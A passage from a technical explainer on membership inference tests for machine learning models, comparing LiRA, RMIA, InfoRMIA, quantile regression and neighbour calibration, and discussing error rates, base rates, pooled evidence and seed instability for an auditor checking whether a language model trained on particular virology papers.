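The average p(x) should cover in-models and out-models equally. The offline version has only out-models, so it guesses the missing half by assuming that training raises every example's probability along the same straight line:

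p_in(x) ≈ a × p_out(x) + (1 − a)

The auditor chooses the value of *a* by running the test on one reference model, using another as the reference. The best value was 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.6 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Setting *a* to 1 removes the correction, and Tao and Shokri cite Hayes and colleagues as finding that this is also the best setting for language models.

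The table gives the true positive rates that Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They did not run the larger sets of reference models on ImageNet.

| Reference models | Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 0.48% | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 1.19% | 2.06% | 0.06% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 1.38% | 3.64% | 0.01% |
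| 4 | RMIA, offline | 2.91% | 7.05% | 0.45% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 3.39% | 10.85% | – |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 4.31% | 11.35% | – |

RMIA's advantage over LiRA is large with a few reference models but small with 254, when LiRA has a slightly higher AUC on CIFAR-100. With one reference model, RMIA still missed nearly 99% of CIFAR-10 members. On ImageNet, the largest of the three datasets, LiRA did no better than guessing, and RMIA with four models found fewer than one member in 200.

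The comparison with offline LiRA may overstate RMIA's advantage. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code for offline LiRA and obtained much less power than Carlini and colleagues had reported. Others have seen the same discrepancy.

RMIA seems to lose less power than LiRA when the reference models are poorly matched to the target. Every test lost power when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the two reference models on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten labels, but RMIA's AUC was still up to 25% higher than LiRA's. In another experiment, the members came from CIFAR-10 and the non-members from CINIC-10. Offline LiRA did little better than guessing in that experiment, and much worse than guessing when the non-members were pure noise.

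The choice of comparison documents may matter as much as the choice of reference models. Suppose again that the target was trained on far more virology than the reference models were, so that its loss is low on every virology paper. If the comparison documents are also virology papers, their ratios rise along with that of the H5N1 paper, and much of the error cancels, which would not happen with ordinary web pages. The auditor therefore needs many papers on the same narrow subject that were certainly not in the target's training data, and may struggle to find them.

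### Removing the steps from the score

RMIA's score can take only as many values as there are comparison documents. With 1,000 of them, every document that beats all 1,000 gets a score of exactly 1, so no threshold can separate these documents, even if the evidence of membership is stronger for some than for others. A pool about a tenth the size of the training set was enough on CIFAR-10, but Tao and Shokri point out that a tenth of a language model's training data is an enormous number of documents.

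Their replacement, InfoRMIA, averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of counting how often it passes a threshold:

score(x) = log [ p(x | θ) / p(x) ] + Σ p(z) log [ p(z) / p(z | θ) ]

The sum runs over the comparison documents, whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. It does not involve x, so it adds the same constant to every score when an auditor tests many documents on one target model. The ranking then depends only on the first term, which compares the target's probability for x with the reference models' average. For this auditor, InfoRMIA is therefore close to difficulty calibration, except that it averages probabilities instead of losses. It also no longer corrects for a target trained on more virology.

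InfoRMIA nevertheless did much better than RMIA in Tao and Shokri's own comparison, which used four reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On GPT-2, a small 2019 language model that they trained further on news articles, InfoRMIA found 12.0% of members, LiRA 1.8% and RMIA 1.6%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 5.8%, 0.12% and 0%, in the same order. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA on both datasets but found fewer members at the low false positive rate, the reverse of what Zarifzadeh and colleagues had found. Ties at the top of RMIA's scale probably account for much of this. In their large experiment on pretrained language models, Hayes and colleagues also found LiRA stronger than RMIA once it had in-models as well as out-models.

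InfoRMIA can also score each token separately, comparing it with every other token in the vocabulary. The auditor then needs no comparison documents, and the second term varies by position. This could help with a long virology paper in which only the table of mutations matters, since an auditor could read the scores for the table alone. Tao and Shokri tried something similar on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on text with invented personal details. The score of a whole passage correlated only weakly with the scores of its private tokens, and two of the ten highest-scoring passages contained no private tokens.

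The gains did not extend to pretrained models. On Pythia, with the one-step checkpoint as the reference, token-level InfoRMIA was close to guessing on everything except GitHub code, where plain loss did about as well. With token scores averaged over each text, InfoRMIA found 0.1% to 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while plain loss found 0.7% to 1.2%, nearly all of them in the GitHub code.

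### Predicting each document's threshold

Quantile regression does without reference models altogether. Bertran and colleagues collect examples that the target did not train on, record the target's score s on each, and train a second model q to predict how high a non-member's score is likely to go. They flag an example x when

s(x) ≥ q(x)

For a false positive rate of α, q should predict the score that only a fraction α of similar non-members would exceed. To get this, they train it to minimise the pinball loss:

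loss(q, s) = max{ α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q) }

With α = 0.01, the loss for predicting one unit too low is 99 times the loss for predicting one unit too high. Training therefore raises the model's predictions until about 1% of the scores lie above them. The auditor needs only the target's scores, not its architecture or training recipe.

Bertran and colleagues prove that the false positive rate equals α over the whole population of non-members, provided that q is the best predictor in a sufficiently flexible class. The rate within a single subject can still differ from α. If virology papers are 1% of the population, a test with an overall rate of 1% could wrongly flag 20% of them, because they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. A second theorem extends the guarantee to chosen groups if the class of predictors can adjust its thresholds for each group. An auditor would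 have to define virology as one of these groups and find enough non-member virology papers to fit its threshold.

Whether quantile regression outperforms LiRA depends on the dataset. Bertran and colleagues report precision, which converts to a true positive rate if members and non-members are equally common. Under that assumption, at a false positive rate of 1%, quantile regression found about 38% of members on ImageNet, and LiRA with eight reference models found about 17%. LiRA found more on CIFAR-10, about 4.9% compared with 1.7%, and on CIFAR-100, 24% compared with 4%. These smaller datasets left only 25,000 images for learning the thresholds.

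Zarifzadeh and colleagues got a less impressive result with quantile regression on ImageNet, identifying only 0.06% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA's figures were also far lower in their experiment, so their ImageNet classifier may have leaked less. They add that the method takes more computation than it appears to, because it requires a separate model for each false positive rate and a lot of tuning, which raised the computing time on ImageNet from 16 hours to 128.

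### Calibrating with neighbours

The cheapest substitute trains nothing. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, keep the formula of offline LiRA but replace the scores of many out-models on one example with the target's own scores on many similar examples x̃₁ to x̃ₙ:

μ_out ≈ (1/n) × Σ s(target, x̃ⱼ)

They estimate the variance from the same scores. They use either similar images from outside the training set or AI-generated variations of the original as neighbours.

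The method assumes that the target's score changes smoothly from an example to its neighbours, so that an unseen neighbour's score approximates what the example would have scored if the target had not trained on it. The neighbours have to be close enough for this to hold, but if they are too close, memorising the example raises their scores too, which makes the memorisation harder to detect. The right distance varies from example to example, and Rita and colleagues found no way to determine it in advance. Scoring the neighbours on an early checkpoint, saved before the target had memorised much, reduced the problem, but a developer who releases open weights may not publish one.

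With generated neighbours and an early checkpoint, the test found 85% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Offline LiRA found 97%, and an earlier one-run test without this calibration found 23%. On CIFAR-100 all three found about 99%, with the uncalibrated test slightly ahead of the neighbour test. These rates are high because Rita and colleagues tested 500 deliberately mislabelled images, which a model can learn only by memorising them. They also report the best of several generator settings. When they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with RelaxLoss, a method meant to make members harder to detect, the neighbour test found 21% and LiRA found 69%.

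Rita and colleagues leave language models to future work. For the H5N1 paper, the obvious neighbours would be rewordings. A language model asked to reword the paper may produce smoother prose with a lower loss in any model than the original. The original would then look like a non-member even if the target had trained on it. Clumsy rewordings would have a higher loss and could lead to a false accusation that the target had trained on the paper.

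## Reading a true positive rate at a low false positive rate

A test can classify examples correctly quite often and still never identify a member with confidence. Carlini and colleagues showed this by running LiRA and several earlier tests on the same models, with 256 reference models for the tests that need them. The table gives each test's balanced accuracy, which is the share of examples it classifies correctly when half are members, and its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50% and a true positive rate of 0.1%.

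| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR | WikiText-103 accuracy | WikiText-103 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Difficulty calibration | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% | 65.4% | 1.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% | 65.7% | 1.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

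On CIFAR-10, LiRA's accuracy is only 4.4 points higher than that of a plain loss threshold, but LiRA finds 8.4% of members at a low false positive rate where the loss threshold finds none. The loss threshold does no better than guessing at false positive rates below 20%, so its accuracy comes from higher rates. An older test by Long and colleagues gives confident predictions only for the 10% of images least like the others. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore just 53.5%, but it finds 2.2% of members at the same low false positive rate, more than any test in the table except LiRA.

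The WikiText-103 figure of 1.4% is the closest of these to an auditor's problem because it comes from a language model. Carlini and colleagues trained that model, a small GPT-2, for 20 passes over about half a million sentences. Repetition tends to strengthen memorisation, so the true positive rate may well be lower for virology papers that appear only once in a large model's training data.

Carlini and colleagues show what average accuracy can hide by comparing two hypothetical tests. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and no better than a coin flip for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first could support an accusation against a developer.

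AUC has the same weakness because it also averages over thresholds with high false positive rates. Among the image classifiers that Carlini and colleagues tested, AUC rose with the gap between training and test accuracy. The ImageNet classifier had a much larger gap than the CIFAR-10 classifier, but CIFAR-10 members were easier to detect at very low false positive rates. Even CIFAR-10 classifiers with identical gaps could differ a hundredfold in the share of members that LiRA found.

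### From AUC to power

When a paper reports only an AUC, a reader can estimate the test's power from it. The conversion is simple if the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

1. Take the score of a random member and subtract the score of a random non-member. The difference follows a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation √2.
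2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so AUC = Φ(d/√2), and d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).
3. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' mean.
4. The share of members above that threshold is TPR = Φ(d − 3.09).

For an AUC of 0.70, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524, so d is 0.74 and the true positive rate is Φ(−2.35), or about 0.9%. For an AUC of 0.80, d is 1.19 and the rate is Φ(−1.90), or about 3%. The invented loss curves for the H5N1 paper had means 0.06 apart and a standard deviation of 0.05, so d was 1.2 and the true positive rate was also about 3%.

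| AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 0.70 | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 0.7% |

The conversion assumes that all documents are about equally detectable, which they usually aren't. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.765 for LiRA on their baseline CIFAR-10 classifiers, which converts to a true positive rate of 1.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The measured rate was 10.3%, presumably because a minority of unusual images were very easy to detect. A plain loss threshold on the same classifiers had an AUC of 0.60, which converts to a true positive rate of 0.3% at the same false positive rate, but the measured rate was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

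In an extreme case, 40% of members might outscore every non-member while the other 60% are indistinguishable from non-members. The AUC would again be 0.70 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5), but the true positive rate would be 40% instead of 0.9%. An auditor who has only the AUC can't tell these cases apart, so it helps to ask for the low end of the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

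### How many non-members a low rate requires

A claim about a very low false positive rate needs a great many known non-members behind it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives among n independent non-members is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A test that flags none of 300 known non-members could therefore have a false positive rate of 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members with no false positives, and a claim of at most 0.001% takes about 300,000. Estimating the rate requires more non-members than bounding it. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 non-members would produce ten expected false positives, and the estimate would still be uncertain by about a third either way.

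Each CIFAR-10 target model in Carlini and colleagues' experiments had 25,000 non-members. A false positive rate of 0.001% is equivalent to 0.25 false positives among them, so for a single target model the threshold must be above every non-member's score. The highest of 25,000 scores varies considerably between models. Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating the attack ten times, but they used the same images each time. For virology, an auditor might struggle to find even 300 suitable non-member papers.

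Small samples also make the true positive rate uncertain. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, propose checking whether a reported rate could be due to chance. They ran LiRA on models built from decision trees, aiming to help reviewers decide whether a model trained on confidential records can leave a secure research facility. Their null hypothesis is that the test picks records at random without replacement, so the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of picking at least as many members as the test flagged. Suppose a test on 200 members and 200 non-members flags three members and no non-members. Its true positive rate is 1.5% with no false positives, which looks better than LiRA's result on WikiText-103. But three random picks would all be members about 12% of the time. If the test flagged five members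 and no non-members, that chance would fall to 3%.

### What a flag means at different base rates

An auditor who has flagged a paper wants to know how likely it is that the developer used it. This is the test's precision, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of members among the candidates:

precision = π × TPR / [ π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ]

The next table applies LiRA's WikiText-103 result, a true positive rate of 1.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, to 100,000 candidate documents.

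| Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 | 50 | 93% |
| 10% | 140 | 90 | 61% |
| 1% | 14 | 99 | 12% |

The test is the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 1.4/0.1, or 14, so the odds after a flag depend on the odds before it. Fourteen is an average over everything above the threshold, so a document with a likelihood ratio well above the threshold is stronger evidence than this, provided that the fitted curves are accurate at such extreme values.

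An auditor can rely less on individual flags when the developer has filtered its training data. If the filter removed 99% of the papers on the auditor's list, the base rate is 1%, and most flags will be false. A flagged paper is even less likely to have been in the training data if the filter removed a larger share.

The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of papers tested. If the developer used none of the 500 papers and the errors are independent, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 39% chance of flagging at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, the auditor would need a rate of about 0.01% per paper, and about 30,000 known non-members to show that the test achieves it.

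### LiRA on models that overfit less

LiRA's high precision in many published results depends on convenient conditions. The experimenters choose the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, half of the examples are members, and the target often fits its training data far more closely than new data. Jebreel and colleagues changed all three conditions. They trained 256 reference models for each setting and used each in turn as the target, setting its threshold to the median of the thresholds for the other 255. They tested three image datasets and one dataset of shopping records, but no language models.

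The baseline CIFAR-10 classifiers had a test accuracy of 93.6%, only about six points below their training accuracy, but their average loss on test images was 71 times their loss on training images. Stronger regularisation, such as mixing images together and randomly switching off parts of the network to reduce overfitting, cut that ratio to 1.9 and slightly improved test accuracy. Adding ImageNet pretraining cut the ratio to 1.4 and raised test accuracy to 97%. Even a developer with nothing to hide therefore has good reasons to train in ways that weaken the membership test.

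The table shows how this affected online LiRA on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set from reference models for an intended false positive rate of 0.1%. The precisions are averages over the target models.

| Classifier | Members found | Precision, 50% base rate | Precision, 10% base rate | Precision, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 2.8% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
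| Regularised and pretrained | 0.6% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

Aiming for a stricter false positive rate improved precision but made the threshold less reliable. At a target rate of 0.001%, thresholds chosen on the target model itself produced no false positives, so precision was 100% at every base rate. This result arose because the same data were used to set the threshold and to evaluate it. With thresholds from reference models, the false positive rate on the regularised classifiers averaged 0.033%, more than 30 times the target, and precision at a base rate of 1% averaged 67%. Sharing the variances across images lowered the false positive rate to 0.002% and raised precision to 80%, so some of the error came from noisy variance estimates for single images.

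Across 41 configurations, the ratio of test loss to training loss predicted LiRA's success well. LiRA was much less successful on models with a ratio below 2. An auditor could ask the developer for the two losses before training reference models, though a low ratio can also mean that a model has learned little.

Jebreel and colleagues then tested whether repeating the experiment would flag the same images. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of examples flagged in every run divided by the number flagged in at least one. They ran the experiment twelve times on regularised CIFAR-10 classifiers, changing only the random seeds. At a target false positive rate of 0.001%, pairs of runs had an average index of about 50%. Across all twelve, 367 images were flagged every time and 4,833 at least once, an index of 7.6%. Combining runs with different training settings and architectures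 lowered the index to 2.5%. At a target rate of 0.1%, the index for the original twelve runs was 15.2%.

These runs retrained everything, including the targets, whereas an auditor has one fixed target and can retrain only the reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) defines consistency as the average Jaccard index between repetitions of a test with the same target and auxiliary data. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier work in which six tests, including LiRA, had an average index below 0.4 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two auditors who followed the same protocol might therefore give a developer rather different lists of papers.

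The likelihood ratios varied less between runs than the lists did. Jebreel and colleagues ranked the images in each run by the gap between the median log ratio of their in-models and that of their out-models, and the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83. The top 2.24% of each ranking had 368 images in common across all twelve runs, almost the same as under the strict threshold. But only 2,280 images made the top 2.24% in at least one run, compared with 4,833 that passed the threshold at least once. Most of the disagreement was near the cutoff. Of the images that were in the top 1% in one run but not in another, about 90% were still in the top 6% in the other run. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA works better for ranking examples than for selecting a small set of them from one run.

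The ranking shows how detectable each image is when a model has trained on it, not which images a particular target was trained on. An auditor could rank the 500 papers this way before looking at the target's scores, to see where a test would have some power, but would still need a threshold to decide about the H5N1 paper.

### Flagging papers from a long list

An auditor testing many documents may accept some false accusations if they are a small share of all accusations. The false discovery rate is the expected share of non-members among the flagged documents. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, show how to limit this rate for LiRA and other tests.

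Their method starts with a calibration set of n known non-members. Each paper on the list gets a p-value, which is the share of the calibration set that looks at least as much like a member as the paper does, counting the paper itself:

p = (1 + number of calibration papers scoring at least as member-like) / (n + 1)

The auditor sorts the T p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the m-th by T/m. Each paper's adjusted value is the smallest of these products from its position onwards, capped at 1. The auditor flags every paper whose adjusted value is at most α. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if the listed and calibration papers are exchangeable (their order carries no information when none of them is a member), the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of non-members on the list.

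The size of the calibration set again limits what the auditor can flag. With 1,000 calibration papers, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. For a list of 500 papers and α = 10%, at least five papers would have to score higher than every calibration paper before the auditor could flag any. Flagging one paper on its own would require at least 4,999 calibration papers.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with LiRA on CIFAR-10, using 64 reference models. They set α to 0.15, and half of the images were non-members. The measured false discovery rate was 0.145, which is within the limit of 0.15 but nearly double the sharper bound of 0.075 that their theorem gives for such a list. The bound is on an average, so a single experiment can exceed it, but an excess this large suggests that some assumption didn't quite hold.

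Similar p-values are used for language models. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the hypotheses to find benchmark questions that several models did not train on, so the error it limits is passing a contaminated question. An auditor who wanted to clear papers this way would need calibration papers known to be in the training data, and the developer would have to supply them.

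### Pooling evidence over many papers

To test the claim that the developer used none of the 500 papers, the auditor can add up the papers' log likelihood ratios to get a single test for the whole list, without deciding about each paper. If the errors are independent and every paper has the same separation d, summing n log ratios multiplies the gap between the means by n and the standard deviation by √n, so the separation of the sum is d√n.

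A weak test becomes strong quite quickly as more papers are tested together. With an AUC of 0.60 for a single paper, d is 0.36 and the power at a false positive rate of 0.1% is only 0.3%. Under the bell-curve model, the power rises to about 10% with 25 papers, 69% with 100 and nearly 100% with 500.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applies this idea to the case of a writer who suspects that a developer trained a model on their book. A linear classifier combines several weak membership scores for each passage, and a t-test compares the suspect passages with held-out ones. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) does the same for the paragraphs of a document or a collection, after fitting its classifier to 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, a test had an AUC of 0.767 when the reference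 was an exact counterfactual of the target. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. However, 13 matched pairs of documents were enough to identify a collection with 80% power. The bell-curve model gives comparable numbers, about 12 pairs at a false positive rate of 5% and 19 at 1%.

The growth with √n requires independent errors, but errors from a single target model are probably not independent. Training runs differ in their starting weights, the order of the data and the rest of the training set. If a run learns virology slightly better than usual, its loss is lower on all 500 papers. Losses on papers that report the same findings in similar words also tend to rise and fall together. The auditor has only one target, and adding papers does not average out an error they all share.

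If the errors on any two papers have a correlation of ρ, the separation of the total becomes

d × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

which can never exceed d/√ρ. With ρ at only 0.05, 500 papers are worth about 19 independent ones, and the near-certain detection in the example above falls to 6.5%. An auditor who ignored the correlation would also set the wrong threshold. It would look like a false positive rate of 0.1% and would really be 27%.

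The results of Jebreel and colleagues show a sign of such shared errors. The false positive rate on their regularised classifiers averaged 0.033% across targets, with a standard deviation of 0.466%, whereas independent errors on 25,000 non-members would give a standard deviation of about 0.01%. The figures would fit one classifier in 256 flagging some 7% of its non-members while the rest flagged almost none. An auditor testing that classifier would see many false flags that appeared to support one another. The same can happen with false discovery control, because it limits only the average share of false flags over many audits. Most audits can have no false flags while a few have almost nothing but false flags.

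The auditor can measure the shared error by treating each out-model as the target and adding up its log ratios over the whole list. The spread of these totals includes any correlation that the training runs produce. But this method requires reference models trained on none of the 500 papers, and the more efficient design, in which each model trains on a random half of the list, doesn't provide any. Even with 64 such models, the auditor would have only 64 totals from which to estimate a false positive rate of 0.1%.

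Those totals would still not reveal a systematic difference between the developer's model and the auditor's. Pooling magnifies a small bias as fast as it magnifies evidence of membership. If the target's loss on virology is 0.01 lower than the out-models' for a reason unrelated to the papers, that is a fifth of a standard deviation for one paper in the worked example. Over 500 papers with otherwise independent errors, it becomes 4.5 standard deviations, and the test would give a p-value of about four in a million for a developer who had used none of them. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about large sets, so instead of using a fixed cutoff such as p = 0.01, it compares the result with that for a second set of texts known to be non-members.

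Pooling also works poorly when a filter misses only a few papers. Suppose the developer removed 490 of the 500 papers and missed ten, each as detectable as the H5N1 paper, with d = 1.2. Those ten would shift the total for the whole list by about half a standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pooled test would detect them only 0.5% of the time, even if the errors were independent. The same test would almost certainly catch a developer who had used all 500.

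## How much power the test has on language models

Many of the true positive rates quoted so far come from image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same small set of photographs. Developers commonly train large language models in a single pass over a far larger body of text, so each document is less likely to have a detectable effect on the model. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models under those conditions, at a larger scale than anyone had before.

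They trained over 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. Their largest training sets held 50 million texts, while earlier studies used fewer than 100,000. The results below use 128 reference models.

The experiments gave the tester advantages that someone auditing a model for virology papers would not have. The target and reference models were trained with the same recipe on data from the same pool, and Hayes and colleagues set each threshold using texts they knew were non-members. They regard their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests that use less compute could achieve on such models.

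### Power by model size

The main experiment trained each model for one pass over about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is roughly the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. The last column of the table gives estimates calculated from each AUC with the bell-curve formula.

| Parameters | AUC | Estimated TPR at 0.1% FPR |
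|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 | 0.3% |
| 85 million | 0.699 | 0.9% |
| 140 million | 0.683 | 0.8% |
| 302 million | 0.689 | 0.8% |
| 489 million | 0.547 | 0.2% |
| 604 million | 0.654 | 0.6% |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 | 0.2% |

The test beat random guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected power to stay about the same, because the training data grew in step with the model. Instead, the true positive rate rose with size up to 302 million parameters and then dropped sharply at 489 million. They suggest that small differences between training runs matter a lot when only a few texts pass the threshold, and that a different rule for choosing the amount of training data might give steadier results.

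The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also be part of the explanation. Changing only how it declined during training had little effect on the 140-million-parameter model, whose AUC stayed between 0.660 and 0.676. But in another experiment with a substantially different learning rate, the same architecture had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass. That gap of about 0.1 is almost as large as the drop between 302 and 489 million parameters. The low AUC at 1 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that the test would fail on even larger models.

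True positive rates have been measured for two models, each trained on 524,288 texts instead of the about 7 million and 15 million that the scaling law recommends. The table averages over more than 120 targets of each size.

| FPR | TPR, 140 million parameters | TPR, 302 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 18.1% |

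These models had AUCs of 0.706 and 0.752, which convert to true positive rates of about 1.0% and 1.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The measured true positive rates are three to four times higher, probably because some members are much easier to detect than others, as on CIFAR-10.

The extreme scores were much less reliable on the full 7 million texts. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model were members and 287 were not. If these came from the whole pool of about 14 million texts, the cutoff had a false positive rate of about 0.004% and a true positive rate of about 0.01%. The bell-curve formula would predict a true positive rate of 0.05% at that false positive rate.

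Being among those 1,000 texts multiplied a text's odds of membership by only 2.5. If members made up 1% of the candidates instead of half, only about 2% of the texts flagged this way would be members. On the smaller training set, passing a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.001% multiplied the odds by about 200. An auditor therefore can't assume that the highest-scoring texts on a list are almost certainly members, even when the reference models match the target closely.

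### Repetition, data size, order and length

Training on the same texts more than once raises the AUC considerably. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. When they instead trained it for two passes over half the dataset, with the same total number of tokens, the AUC was 0.744. For the 140-million-parameter model trained on 7 million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

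Repeated passes over the training data raise the test's AUC more when the dataset is small for the model. When the 140-million-parameter model was trained on only about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen. Hayes and colleagues treat this as a deliberate case of overtraining, since few developers would pretrain a large model this way.

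More training passes over the data do not always help the test at low false positive rates. In the 44-million-parameter experiment, the test found fewer members at small false positive rates after the second pass than after the first, although the AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.744. In the ten-pass experiment, the test also found more members after later passes at loose thresholds, but fewer at very strict ones. So an auditor who learns that a developer trained on its data several times should expect a higher AUC, but not necessarily more flagged papers at a threshold strict enough for an accusation.

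The test works better on larger models when the amount of training data stays the same. Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes on about 8.3 million texts, repeating the experiment 16 times with different random seeds. The average true positive rate rose with model size at every false positive rate they examined. Results for larger models also varied more between runs, especially at strict thresholds. In one run, the AUC was similar to that of the other runs, but the test failed almost completely at low false positive rates.

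Reducing the data while keeping the model fixed has a less regular effect. The 140-million-parameter model made one pass over datasets of between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The test's AUC was highest, at 0.753, with about 1 million texts, and below 0.7 with 50,000 and with 10 million. One pass over 50,000 texts probably gives the model too few training steps to learn much about any of them.

The order of the training data also matters. Hayes and colleagues calculated how often the test judged each member more likely than not to have been in the training data, and found higher rates for texts the model saw late in training. The model seems to partly forget texts it saw early. Rates for texts from the same point in training could still differ by more than 15 percentage points. The average rate across all members was only 54%, even though a threshold of "more likely than not" is far looser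 than an auditor would use.

Texts tended to be easier to detect if they were longer, had a larger share of tokens outside the model's vocabulary, or had more words that are rare in the rest of the collection. Virology papers are long and full of technical terms, which might make them easier to detect unless the corpus contains many similar papers. The models in these experiments process only short texts, so the results don't show whether the advantage of length extends to a full paper.

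Duplicates within C4 made almost no difference to the average result. When Hayes and colleagues removed texts that shared a long enough opening with another text, about 4% of the collection, the AUC went from 0.683 to 0.680. But the AUC averages over every text, so it would hardly move even if repetition made the duplicated 4% much easier to detect. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how detectable a particular paper is when it appears many times.

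### Decisions that depend on the training seed

Two runs of a test can have the same true positive rate whether they find the same members or different ones. Jebreel and Sánchez retrained both the targets and the reference models when they compared lists of flagged images, while Hayes and colleagues retrained only the target. They trained 125 copies of the 140-million-parameter model and 127 of the 302-million-parameter model, all on the same 524,288 texts, and changed only the seed that sets the order of the texts. The developer could equally well have ended up with any of these copies.

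For each text they estimated a flip rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen copies lead to different decisions about it. If the test flags the text in a share θ of all possible copies, then

flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ)

The flip rate is 0 if the test always makes the same decision and 0.5 if it flags the text half the time. Hayes and colleagues call a decision statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip when a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level cannot reject θ = 0.5. With 125 copies, this covers any text that the test flags in 52 to 73 of them.

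The averages hardly varied between copies. The AUC had a standard deviation of 0.004 for the smaller model and 0.007 for the larger one. Individual decisions were much less stable, as the next table shows.

| FPR | Members with coin-flip decisions, 140 million parameters | Members with coin-flip decisions, 302 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.65% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 33.4% |

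The shares at 0.1% look small mainly because the test misses most members in nearly every copy, and a consistent miss counts as a stable decision. Among the members it did find in the larger model at this rate, about 15% were coin flips, and 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4. At a false positive rate of 1%, Hayes and colleagues found no clear member with a stable decision for the larger model, even when they allowed a flip rate of 0.2, meaning the test would flag the member in about 89% of copies.

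Part of the instability probably comes from the order of the data. Each new seed moves a text to a different point in training, and the test detects texts more easily when they appear late. The threshold also changes, because it is set from each copy's own non-members. Looser thresholds fall where the scores of members and non-members overlap more, so a small change in a text's score or the threshold can reverse a decision.

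Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct flag on one of these texts reflects luck rather than reliable knowledge of membership. That seems too strong when an auditor has one fixed model to judge. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test flags a coin-flip member in about half the copies of the smaller model, compared with 3% for the average member. Coin-flip members are therefore among the easiest to detect. Results for non-members rarely change between copies at this threshold, and over 99.7% of non-members had a flip rate below 0.1. A flag can therefore be good evidence of membership even if another training run would not have produced it.

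The instability weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If the test misses the H5N1 paper, training on the same data in a different order might have led to a flag, and the auditor cannot tell this from one copy of the model. Retraining the target would not reliably confirm a flag either, since the test could easily give the opposite result on the second model even if the paper is a true member.

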